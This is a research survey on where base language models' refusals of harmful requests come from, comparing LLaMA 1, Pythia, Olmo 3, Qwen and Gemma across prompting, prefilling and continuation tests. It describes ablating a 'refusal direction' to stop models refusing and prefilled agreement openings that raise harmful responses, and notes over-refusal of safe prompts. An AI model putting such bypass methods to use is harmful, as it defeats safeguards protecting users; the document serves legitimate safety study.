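LLaMA 1 7B is the best available test of what a model learns about refusing without ChatGPT transcripts. Its web text predates ChatGPT, and the 2024 team considered its other sources, such as books and code, unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. LLaMA 1 was brief and blunt, while Vicuna, its chat-tuned version, gave long moral explanations. Many of LLaMA 1's refusals were incompetent refusals, in which the model claimed that it did not understand or could not help.

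Pythia 12B is another model from before ChatGPT. It was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text compiled in 2020. Its refusal rate was 13% with plain dialogue labels and 100% with the introduction written for Vicuna added. These figures come from an online comment by a member of the 2024 team, who noted that the model often produced nonsense.

Both models' training text may have included machine dialogue. Customer-service bots and voice assistants were apologising for not understanding long before 2022, and people posted those exchanges too. A model that learned from them might produce this sort of incompetent refusal.

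The team also found a difference inside the models. Earlier, Arditi and colleagues had located a "refusal direction" in chat-tuned models, a pattern of internal activity that is stronger for harmful requests and on which refusals depend. They found the same pattern in four base models when these processed harmful instructions, even though they wrote in the same paper that base models do not refuse. The 2024 team computed such a direction r̂ from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and removed it from every activation x of the base models:

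x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

This almost entirely stopped the base versions of Qwen and Gemma from refusing harmful requests, as it does in chat-tuned models. It did not work on the base version of LLaMA 1, but it worked on Vicuna with a direction computed from Vicuna's own activations.

The result fits the idea that Qwen and Gemma learned to refuse like chatbots during pretraining, while LLaMA 1 learned something else. But the team pointed out that LLaMA 1 is a less capable model and that newer pretraining methods might explain the difference. LLaMA 1 may also refuse through several directions, or through one that the 32 pairs did not capture.

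### Objection, ignorance or incapacity

Base models may refuse because people usually refuse when someone asks for help with something bad. The main evidence for this is that LLaMA 1 refused so often without having seen ChatGPT's refusals. The wording of its refusals is harder to explain this way, because people who object to a request will often say so, but LLaMA 1 frequently responded that it didn't know. Pythia's 13% refusal rate is also low if people mostly turn such requests down, although Pythia often writes nonsense and so may fail to express an objection it has learned to predict.

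A member of the 2024 team later offered a simpler guess, that "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" is extremely common online. This explains the refusals that claim inability better than moral objection does. However, people also say this in reply to harmless questions, so if the phrase's popularity were the only cause, the models would refuse harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. The three base models in the 2024 test apparently refused few harmless requests.

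The guess could still be right if harmful requests tend to ask about things that fewer people know. A stranger on a forum is more likely to know how to boil an egg than how to forge a passport. A model could therefore learn to reply that it doesn't know more often when a request is harmful, without having any tendency to avoid harm. Harmless questions on equally obscure subjects, such as how to re-tune a church organ, would test this. If LLaMA 1 replied that it didn't know just as often to those, its refusals would not be evidence of harm aversion.

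Some apparent refusals may also be plain failures, since LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction and Pythia often produced nonsense. This makes Pythia's 100% refusal rate with Vicuna's introduction suspicious. The introduction describes an assistant that gives helpful and detailed answers, so a capable model would have no obvious reason to start refusing everything harmful. The comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same introduction, so Pythia may have been refusing those too.

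A lack of ability cannot explain why newer models refuse. Wang and colleagues gave the base model Olmo-3-7B the requests in XSTest with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, and let it write its own openings. It refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests but only 5.5% of the safe ones, which use similar language, so it evidently distinguished between them. It refused all eight times it was asked how to commit a massacre. The one refusal they print begins "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which sounds much more like a chatbot than a person.

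Olmo 3's selectivity is still weak evidence that it learned disapproval from human writing, because a model that imitates a good chatbot will also refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Its stock apology and known instruction data make imitation the more likely explanation. The same is true of the chat-like refusals of Qwen and Gemma, though there is less evidence about their training data. LLaMA 1 shows that a model can refuse often without training on ChatGPT transcripts. The refusals it learned from older text were often pleas of ignorance, judging by their wording.

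### Searching the training text

The Pile and the Olmo 3 data are public, so anyone can in principle look for the source of a refusal. A count of refusal phrases by source and date would show how many came from people, how many from scraped transcripts and how many from added instruction data. So far the evidence is much more limited. One reader of the comment about Pythia searched the Pile for refusals like the model's and found none. The search was informal, and a language model can combine common phrases into a sentence that appears nowhere in its training text.

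Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data, each containing a paragraph that starts with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Text in the form of a refusal was therefore present at both stages. The size of their collection does not show how common such documents are. The search phrases also do not show who wrote the text, because "I'm sorry" could begin a chatbot's refusal, a letter of condolence or a line in a novel.

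They then compared the model's internal states while it answered XSTest requests with its states while it read 1,186 of these documents. When they began the model's answer with "I'm sorry", its states moved closer to those for the refusal documents. Some of this similarity comes from the method, since they recorded the reference states at the same kinds of phrase. They also caution that the similarity does not measure how much any source contributed to a response, so the comparison cannot show whether Olmo 3's refusals came from web pages, the Tülu conversations or somewhere else.

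The order of Olmo 3's training allows a more direct test. The developers added the Tülu conversations only at mid-training, and Wang and colleagues had access to checkpoints from before and after that stage, which they used to study mathematical reasoning. If the earlier checkpoint rarely refused harmful requests and the later one often did, the mid-training data would be the likely cause. If both refused equally often, the refusals would have to come from the web text or something else in the first stage.

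### What released models cannot separate

Compared with one another, released models differ in too many respects to isolate the effect of chatbot text.

| Base model | Date of training text | Known additions or filtering | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Before ChatGPT | None reported that would add refusals | 13% with plain labels; often nonsense |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Web text from before November 2022 | None reported that would add refusals | About half; short, blunt, often incompetent |
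| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Extends past ChatGPT's release | Probably instruction data, judging by the Qwen2 report | Many like a chatbot's |
| Gemma 2 9B | Extends past ChatGPT's release | Safety filtering | Many like a chatbot's |
| Olmo-3-7B | Includes web pages from 2025 | Instruction data, reasoning traces and other synthetic text | 56.3% of unsafe XSTest requests; stock apologies |

The training text gets newer further down the table, and developers got better at selecting it over the same years. The models also vary in size, but size does not predict the wording. Qwen 1.5 has about one twenty-fourth as many parameters as Pythia, yet its refusals were much closer to a chatbot's. This is evidence that the main cause is the data rather than size, but it doesn't show whether scraped transcripts, instruction data or generally cleaner text is responsible. The prompts also differed, and Olmo 3 answered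 a different set of requests.

A better comparison would hold the architecture and the amount of training constant and change only the text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, a base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, comes close because it has a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute. *Introducing talkie* compares such pairs of models on Python programming problems. Harmful requests would be an interesting next test, because any refusals by the pre-1931 model could hardly come from chatbot transcripts. But the modern counterpart was also trained on advice forums, software manuals and nearly a century of other writing that the pre-1931 model lacks, so a difference in their refusals could not be attributed to chatbot transcripts alone. Isolating the effect of the transcripts would require training two models on the same modern corpus, with the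 transcripts removed from one copy.

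## Controlled changes of context: opening words, speakers and examples

A refusal rate from a single prompt reflects both how readily a model begins to refuse and what it writes once it has begun. Researchers can separate the two by writing the first words of the reply themselves. They can also keep the request fixed and change who is supposed to answer it, or which other replies appear earlier in the prompt. A general aversion to harm should persist across most of these changes.

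### Separating the opening from the rest

Let x be the request together with its prompt template, c the opening of the reply and y everything after the opening. Wang and colleagues write the probability of the whole reply as

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

This is the product rule of probability, so it holds for any language model. The first factor is the probability that the model generates this opening on its own. The second is the probability of the rest, given the opening. When an experimenter prefills the opening, only the second factor affects the result.

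The two factors can be very different. Suppose a base model begins its reply to the diary question with "I'm sorry" 10% of the time, and refuses in 95% of the replies that begin that way. Direct prompting would produce nine or ten such refusals per hundred replies, while prefilling "I'm sorry" would produce about 95, because every reply would begin with those words.

A high refusal rate after a prefilled refusal does not require any aversion to harm. By Bayes' rule,

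odds(refusal | x, c) = odds(refusal | x) × p(c | refusal, x) / p(c | answer, x)

Suppose a model would refuse a certain request only 5% of the time, and refusals are a hundred times as likely as answers to begin with "I cannot". Starting the response with those words raises the odds of a refusal from 1:19 to 100:19, a probability of 84%. A model that nearly always complies would mostly refuse after this opening, simply because people who are about to explain something seldom begin by saying that they can't.

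The more ambiguous the opening is, the less it changes the odds of a refusal. "I cannot" could continue as "I cannot believe she still keeps a diary", followed by an explanation of the lock, whereas "I cannot fulfill" is unlikely to lead to anything but a refusal.

### Refusal openings for Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues tested five refusal openings on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using the same 330 requests and scoring as in their direct test.

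| Supplied opening | Harmful-response rate, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful-response rate, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The chat-tuned versions gave no harmful responses after any of these openings.

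Less ambiguous openings led to fewer harmful responses. Adding "fulfill" to "I cannot" cut the rate by about two thirds in both models, and adding "but I cannot" to "I apologize" cut it by 85% in Llama and 93% in Gemma. This is what we would expect if the models infer what kind of reply they are continuing. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that after the start of a refusal, text normally continues without fulfilling the request, and that a model should learn this pattern in pretraining.

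Gemma gave more harmful responses than Llama without a supplied opening, but fewer after each of the five openings. The difference after "I apologize" was negligible. Gemma apparently started refusals less often than Llama but finished them more consistently. Which model seems more averse to harm therefore depends on whether the test measures starting a refusal or finishing one.

The openings can also account for most of the difference between a base model and its chat-tuned version. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Suppose the base model received such openings equally often and continued them as it did in the experiment, with between 5.4% and 16.4% harmful responses, while the other 3.9% of its responses were harmful at the usual rate of 68.6%. The overall rate would then lie between

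0.961 × 5.4% + 0.039 × 68.6% ≈ 8%

and

0.961 × 16.4% + 0.039 × 68.6% ≈ 18%

The chat-tuned model's actual rate was 0%. On these figures, changing only the openings would close roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the gap. Gemma's chat-tuned version began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable". The same calculation for Gemma gives a rate of about 7%, compared with an actual rate of 2.1%.

This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the base model would continue these openings at the experiment's average rates, whichever requests they came with. It may understate the effect of openings, because the chat-tuned model's own refusals are much longer than the openings the experimenters supplied, and each further word makes an answer less likely. Still, the chat-tuned models did better than the base models after identical openings, so chat tuning must have changed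 the continuations too. Qi and colleagues write in their introduction that "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as aligned models. "Nearly as safe" would be more accurate, since the Llama base model still gave about 18 fully harmful responses to the 330 requests.

The experiment included no harmless requests. If the same openings would also have stopped the models from answering harmless requests, such as how to boil an egg, the low harmful-response rates are only weak evidence that the models were reacting to harm.

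### Apologies, agreement and deliberation in Olmo 3

Wang and colleagues tested the base model Olmo-3-7B on the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts of XSTest. They kept the layout the same and changed only the opening after the "Assistant:" label. They generated eight replies to each prompt and used a judge model, WildGuard, to label them.

To choose the openings, they first looked for ones that Olmo was likely to produce, which also measured the first factor. They used 100 unsafe and 100 harmless requests from other collections. On the unsafe requests, "I'm sorry" was the sixth most probable opening, and a word of agreement ranked in the top three. On the harmless requests, "I'm sorry" did not make the top twenty, and a word of agreement ranked only twelfth. Olmo therefore distinguished between the two kinds of request before it had written a word, but both apology and agreement were among its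 likely openings for unsafe requests.

Supplying the openings changed the replies drastically.

| Opening | Refusals, unsafe requests | Refusals, safe requests | Harmful responses, unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| A word of agreement | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| "Okay," on the same line as the label | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
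| "Okay" in a new paragraph, after a full stop | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

When the supplied opening was an apology, the model refused nearly everything. One safe prompt asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. With no supplied opening, the model answered this in all eight replies, but an apology could make it refuse. If the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma behave similarly, their low harmful-response rates after a refusal opening mainly show that they can finish a refusal.

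The two "Okay" openings are harder to explain because they use the same word. To find out what mattered, Wang and colleagues kept the comma in both versions and changed only what came before the word. Adding a full stop and a blank line before "Okay," raised refusals of unsafe requests from 38.3% to 81.9% and cut harmful responses from 42.4% to 0.2%. Refusals of safe requests fell from 9.2% to 4.3%, so the change made the model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, as well as more cautious.

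The replies also differed in style. When "Okay" was on the same line, they were about 140 tokens long and often went straight into an answer. When it was in a new paragraph, they were about 600 tokens long, and the model first described what the user was asking and then considered how to respond. When the request was about committing a massacre, the model called it "a serious and illegal question" and refused all eight times.

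The style of this apparent moral reflection matches the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, most of which start with "Okay". Other companies' models, including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, wrote many of these traces. People rarely write out what they think "the user" wants before answering a question, so Olmo's deliberation probably comes more from other chat-tuned models than from ordinary human prose.

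The model's internal states partly support this. At the word "Okay" in the new-paragraph version, all of the most similar states in a reference collection of training text came from reasoning traces, compared with 25% in the same-line version. But the similarity faded quickly. In the later parts of the replies, the share was 11% to 16% for the new-paragraph version and 4% for the same-line version.

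Wang and colleagues showed by retraining the model that such associations can come from the training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mix and trained the model on it. The model then solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems when its answer began with "Chicken" in a new paragraph, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited mix. They did not repeat the experiment with refusals, so the link between the reasoning traces and Olmo's more selective refusals is still a correlation.

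Two other base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, responded to apologies and agreement much as Olmo did. But when "Okay" began a new paragraph, they refused fewer unsafe requests, whereas Olmo refused more. The word's effect evidently depends on what followed it in each model's training text.

### Changing who answers

Besides supplying the speaker's first words, a prompt can change the reply by describing the speaker. In the informal check on Pythia 12B, the refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant.

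That check changed several things at once, any of which might have mattered. The longer prompt called the assistant an artificial intelligence, described its answers as helpful, detailed and polite, mentioned a curious user and put the speaker labels in capitals.

A reader of the 2024 results expected a base model to predict much less scrupulous behaviour from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Checking this would test the simulator view more directly, but researchers do not seem to have tried exactly this on base models. In the nearest experiment, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied how Olmo-3-7B represents evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during pretraining.

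Since base models are not trained to obey instructions about how to behave, the researchers described a character in the third person and let the model continue. One description stated that a man called Alex acts with intent to cause harm, and the text then described a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet. A second description gave the opposite trait. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. They then averaged the model's internal activations over each group and took the difference:

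v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for continuations that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average for those that show its opposite. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes tests whether v captures the trait. If it does, the text should show more of the trait.

The vector for evil reached its full effect within about 12 billion tokens, a fraction of one per cent of pretraining, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to evil being simple to express and common online. Across the traits, the share of continuations that matched the description generally rose during pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results. An aversion to harm that built up from human text and applied to every character would be expected to make the model less likely to write Alex as described as pretraining went on.

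However, a model that writes a villain won't necessarily comply with a harmful request, just as a novelist can portray a thief convincingly and still decline to plan a burglary. Nobody in the experiment asks Alex for help, and the situations are ordinary ones in which he could behave well or badly. The experiment therefore supports the half of the henchman prediction that a base model will write a character with bad intentions when the context describes one. It doesn't measure how often that character would help someone else do harm.

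Lu and colleagues changed the speaker by altering the model's activations instead of the text. They took the assistant direction from the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each strength. When they added the direction more strongly, more completions described therapists, consultants and other supportive professions, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly or kind more often.

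Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits mainly from human characters who are helpful and harmless. The completions are better evidence for "helpful" than for "harmless", because neither sentence involves a harmful request.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, at the start of a conversation, models assigned a persona followed harmful requests more often than the same models without one, but also refused harmless requests more often. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the unsafe requests and behaved more like the models without a persona. These models follow instructions and are probably chat-tuned, so the result is only indirect evidence about pretraining. It suggests that a persona can change more than the speaker's scruples, because less scrupulous characters should not refuse harmless requests more often.

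A proper henchman test would keep the request and the layout fixed and change only the description of whoever answers. It would include harmless requests, because a henchman may refuse those too out of surliness. It would also include a scrupulous character who is not an assistant, such as a nurse, to distinguish human disapproval from imitation of chatbots. If the model has a general aversion to harm, even the henchman should refuse harmful requests clearly more often than harmless ones.

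### Learning from replies without requests

A prompt can show how the speaker replies instead of describing the speaker. Ganguli and colleagues made one of the early comparisons of plain and prompted language models in 2022, when they studied attempts to provoke harmful output. In 2023, Lin and colleagues devised URIAL, a fixed prompt that makes a base model behave as an assistant without any tuning. It consists of a short introduction and four sample exchanges, one of which is an unsafe request followed by a refusal.

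An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested how much of this a base model needs. Their method, response tuning, trains a model on replies without the requests they answer, so it can learn how an assistant writes but not which request calls for which reply. They compared it with ordinary tuning on requests paired with replies. Each training set had 1,000 examples, to which they added up to 500 refusals that stated the safety rule behind them.

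The models tuned on general instructions alone, without added refusals, also serve as a control that the separate 2026 study *Refuse without Refusal* lacked. An and colleagues tested these models on unsafe requests from four collections. The table gives average refusal rates for the models tuned on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers that human annotators wrote.

| Base model | Pairs, no added refusals | Pairs, 100 added refusals | Replies only, no added refusals | Replies only, 500 added refusals |
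|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 87% | 43% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 89% | 19% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 77% | 36% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 13% | 87% | 18% | 39% |

After tuning on ordinary human-written pairs, all four models behaved as assistants but refused at most 22% of unsafe requests. This strengthens the earlier, weaker evidence from Dolphin and Mistral that learning to answer as an assistant does not by itself bring out a strong aversion to harm. Adding just 100 refusals, about a tenth as many as the general examples, raised the refusal rates to between 77% and 89%.

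The source of the general examples also affected refusal rates. When GPT-4 had written the replies, Llama-3.1-8B refused 38% of the unsafe requests after paired tuning without added refusals, and Gemma-2-9B refused 32%. The increase was much smaller for Mistral and the smaller Gemma, to 20% and 19%. One possible reason for the increases is that GPT-4's replies carried over some of its tendency to refuse.

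The models trained only on replies are more informative about pretraining, because nothing in their tuning linked refusals to harmful requests. With 500 added refusals, the Llama model refused 81% of the unsafe XSTest requests and 22% of the safe ones. The rates were 76% and 18% for Gemma-2-9B, and 57% and 7% for Mistral. If the models had only learned to write refusals more often, they should have refused safe and unsafe requests about equally. They must have relied on what they had learned in pretraining about which requests get refused.

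The models may have done this by matching topics. Each added refusal included the rule behind it, so a refusal that mentions illegal drugs fits a question about drugs better than one about gardening, and a model that is good at predicting text will put the two together. To do this, the model has to recognise what a request is about, but it doesn't have to be reluctant to answer. Mistral still refused only 39% of unsafe requests on average, which suggests that the ability varies considerably between models.

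The baseline refusal rate of the reply-only models may overstate how often they actually refuse. Llama refused 43% of unsafe requests after training on replies with no added refusals, about twice as many as after training on request-reply pairs. The judge was told to count a response as a refusal if it made no attempt to provide the information. A reply that misunderstood the request or wandered off the subject would therefore count, and a model that was not trained on requests and replies together may produce more of these. The judge was right on 98.33% of 120 responses, half of them chosen as difficult cases, but those cases were disguised compliance and soft refusals, so they would not show how it handles irrelevant text.

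An and colleagues also tried a version without any training. They removed the requests from URIAL and kept only the four sample replies, including the refusal. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered 1,000 test instructions, some unsafe, and GPT-4 rated their replies about as highly as those given with the full URIAL prompt. Both prompts did far better than a bare template with only query and answer headings.

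The sample refusal may not explain the models' good safety ratings by itself. Both versions of URIAL also begin with an introduction that describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, forbids harmful or illegal content and allows the assistant to reject controversial topics. The bare template has neither the introduction nor the examples, so the ratings could come from the refusal, the stated rules or the description of the speaker. Testing the introduction and the examples separately would show which of them the models relied on.

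Examples can also work in the opposite direction and make a base model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### What stays constant

Olmo's refusal rate on the same 200 unsafe requests ranged from 17.7% to 99.4%, depending on a few tokens at the start of the reply. An unfamiliar combination of a full stop, a blank line and a common word made the difference between 0.2% and 42.4% of the replies being harmful. A strong aversion that held across contexts would not vary so much with such small changes.

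A weaker tendency could still be present in all of these conditions. Dividing the odds of refusing an unsafe request by the odds of refusing a safe one is one way to check. The published rates give a ratio of about 22 with no supplied opening, 20 after an apology and 103 after "Okay" in a new paragraph. The ratio is still about 6 after agreement or the same-line "Okay". So the harmfulness of the request made a refusal more likely in every condition, even when the reply began by agreeing to help.

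In a simple model of these results, the log-odds of a refusal are the sum of a term for the context and a term for the harmfulness of the request. The harmfulness term was positive under every opening in the table, but its size varied. After a word of agreement, it was too small to prevent harmful content, which appeared in 56.5% of the replies. Olmo consistently distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but harm aversion would also require it to reliably avoid helping with the harmful ones, which it did not do.

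Even this smaller constant effect may come from the chatbot text in Olmo's training data rather than from human writing. Repeating the measurements on LLaMA 1 or Pythia would help settle this. In every condition, the text after the label was the reply of an "Assistant" to a "User". But a general aversion should also affect how base models continue stories, articles and abusive comments that have no assistant and no request to refuse.

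## Continuation tests: harmful stories, toxic passages and unfinished instructions

In a continuation test, the experimenter supplies the beginning of a story, an article or a set of instructions, and the model writes what comes next, as it learned to do in pretraining. There is no user or assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a simple example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B wrote "George W. Bush" and continued with a governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a stray date, like a trivia page on the web. Tülu 3 405B, a chat-tuned version of the same model, gave only the name.

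Questions put base models at a disadvantage, and unfinished sentences do the same to chat-tuned models, so any comparison of the two on the same text partly measures how well the format suits each. In *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the base version of Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral, treated an instruction as text to complete, while the chat-tuned version answered it. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested how models complete sentences beginning "We are", but GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed incomplete. When asked for help finishing the sentence, it wrote a string of near-identical lines about being ready for any challenge.

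### What comes next in a novel, a news report and a manual

Suppose a text breaks off as a burglar starts climbing through a kitchen window. In a crime novel, he probably climbs in, because few novels have the burglar change his mind at that point. In a news report, the next sentence probably mentions the police or a court, and may quote a neighbour. If the text is a manual that has reached step three, step four comes next, because people who object to a manual's purpose rarely write one.

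The share of harmful continuations therefore depends heavily on which genres a test includes. To find out whether a model is more reluctant than its training text, we would need to know how people continued the same passages. Let h(x) be the probability that a human text beginning with x goes on to the harmful act, and m(x) the probability that the model's continuation does. The difference is

d(x) = h(x) − m(x)

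A perfect simulator would have a d of zero in every genre, even one full of disapproval of harm. A general aversion to harm would make d positive in novels, news reports and manuals. A weak model could also have a positive d, because it may lose track of the story before the burglar gets inside. The test therefore needs harmless passages of similar difficulty for comparison.

### Who objects in a story

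One way a continuation can express disapproval is through a character. In a story about a boy who opens his sister's diary, his friend might tell him to put it back, though the boy may read on anyway. Stories often need someone to object, so a model that includes such a friend may just be good at writing stories.

The narrator might instead call it a mean thing to do. This disapproval has more authority, since readers usually rely on the narrator to judge the scene, but the narrator still describes what happens. For example, a narrator can condemn a burglary at length and still include every detail of how the burglar got in.

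The text could also break off with a line saying that the story will not continue because it involves an invasion of privacy. Only this kind of continuation resembles an assistant's refusal, because it withholds what the context called for. Human authors seldom write such lines, since a novelist who dislikes a scene leaves it out without telling readers. The nearest human equivalents are probably a moderator's notice on a forum or a newspaper's decision not to print a criminal's method. Chatbot transcripts, however, contain many stories that an assistant declined to finish. If a base model interrupts ordinary prose with an apology, the cause is therefore more likely to be chatbot transcripts in its training data than disapproval learned from human writing.

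### Harmful requests as unfinished text

The completion test in *Safety Pretraining* comes closest to measuring how base models continue harmful instructions. *Safety Pretraining* rewrote existing collections of harmful requests as the beginnings of texts, so that a base model could continue them without a chat format. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining, tested as a baseline for models pretrained on altered text, produced harmful completions 44.1% of the time.

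A judge model labelled each completion yes or no. *Safety Pretraining* counts a completion as harmful only if it is a clear and substantial instance of the behaviour. Vague, very short or benign text does not count, nor does text that merely discusses or reacts to the behaviour. If the behaviour involves programming, the completion must contain code. The other 55.9% are the completions that did not meet these criteria, for whatever reason.

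The invented examples below show how much that remainder can include. In each, the prompt is "To read your sister's diary without her noticing, start by", and the judge treats reading the diary as harmful.

| Continuation | What happened | Harmful under the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| "finding out where she keeps the key", followed by detailed steps | The model carried on with the instructions | Yes |
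| "asking yourself how you would feel if she read yours" | Disapproval | No |
| "being careful." | Too vague to help anyone | No |
| "browsing our range of lockable diaries" | Change of subject | No |
| "start by start by start by" | Incoherence | No |

Only the second row is evidence of disapproval, and even that continuation might later explain where to find the key. The published results don't divide the remainder into these categories, so disapproval could account for most of it or very little.

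Incapacity may explain a good part of this, since the model is small and solved only 7.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A model this weak will often fail to produce clear, substantial instructions for anything. However, a harmful response need not be very coherent. *Safety Pretraining* gives, as an example of harmful output, a blog post by SmolLM-1.7B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model of the same size, on why everyone over fifty should die. The post misuses the word "gerontocracy", which means rule by the old, as a name for this policy.

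The sampling settings also affect the result. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reused the test with the same settings as the earlier work. At each step, the model chose among the ten most probable tokens, and each completion stopped after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. An article whose first 200 words are background would count as harmless even if the instructions were about to begin. A longer story in which the narrator condemns the crime only at the end would be cut off before the condemnation.

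The 44.1% rate is lower than the rates Qi and colleagues measured for the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, but the models, prompts and judges all differ, so this doesn't show that unfinished text elicits less harmful output than questions do. The model is also not typical, because much of its training data came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Sam and colleagues note that selecting for educational content also tends to reduce toxicity, so a model trained on less filtered web text might have had a higher rate.

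Comparing the 44.1% directly with the rate after chat tuning would also be misleading, because both the model and the test format changed. After the developers tuned the ordinary model on conversations and safety examples, its harmful-response rate was below 2%, but they measured this with ordinary harmful requests rather than unfinished text. The unfinished-text test also lacks harmless completions, which would show how often the model strays from any set of instructions, harmful or not.

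### Toxic sentences and their second halves

Toxic text is another kind of harmful continuation, and researchers studied it well before chatbots became common. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half and had language models write a new second half. They scored the text with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They called a text toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

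Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, with a label for web text | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, with a label for Wikipedia | 82% | 44% |

These figures look worse than they would for single continuations. If q is the chance that one continuation is toxic and every prompt has the same q, then the chance of at least one in 25 is

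1 − (1 − q)²⁵

For GPT-3, this gives a q of about 2.7% after non-toxic prompts and 7.8% after toxic ones. The true averages must be higher, because prompts differ and one that produces 25 toxic continuations still counts only once. Even so, the model may have given inoffensive continuations to most non-toxic prompts most of the time.

Many of the non-toxic prompts were also less neutral than they sound. Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic. Only about 22,000 of the first halves were toxic, so more than a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts came from sentences that turned toxic later. Some of the prompts that made every model produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or in the words "full of", so both a reader and a language model could predict what was coming.

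This selection also makes it hard to compare the models with the people who wrote the sentences. In the original text, the toxicity of the first half had a slight negative correlation (−0.08) with that of the second. This correlation reflects the choice of sentences as well as how people write, because if a researcher picks a sentence for its overall toxicity and its first half is mild, the second half will usually be the toxic part. The correlation therefore can't serve as the human baseline h(x) or show that people tend to calm down after a toxic opening while models carry on.

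The model CTRL accepts a label for the type of text it should write. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia label made its output much less toxic than that of the other models. The table shows that the label made little difference when CTRL was given half a sentence to continue, apparently because that text influenced the output more than the label did.

Later studies measured the link between prompt and continuation more directly. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a large Google base model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of its prompts. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), the correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for models tuned to follow instructions, and 0.49 for models further tuned on people's preferences. For the preference-tuned models, the correlation was 0.43 when prompts had low toxicity but only 0.16 when they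 had high toxicity. Chat tuning therefore seems to weaken the prompt's influence most when the prompt is highly toxic, which is when a reluctance to join in would matter.

### Base and chat-tuned versions on toxic prompts

Chat tuning has not always had a large effect on toxicity. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the tuning method behind early ChatGPT, found only a small improvement over GPT-3 on *RealToxicityPrompts*. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced toxic text for about 1% of non-toxic prompts, again with 25 attempts at each. The figure for GPT-3 in Gehman and colleagues' test was 50%, though the two studies may have used different prompts.

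These companies did not release matching pairs of models, but later studies could use open ones. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that toxicity fell after instruction tuning in all four Llama and Gemma models it covered. The Gemma models were less toxic than Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both before and after tuning. In Qi and colleagues' direct test, however, the Gemma base model gave more harmful answers than the Llama one. The two studies may not have used the same Gemma models. Still, filtering offensive language out of the training text would not necessarily stop a model from politely answering a harmful request.

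*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), a small study, compared two pairs of models on prompts from *DecodingTrust*.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
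| Mistral 7B, chat-tuned | 79.26% | 4.67% |

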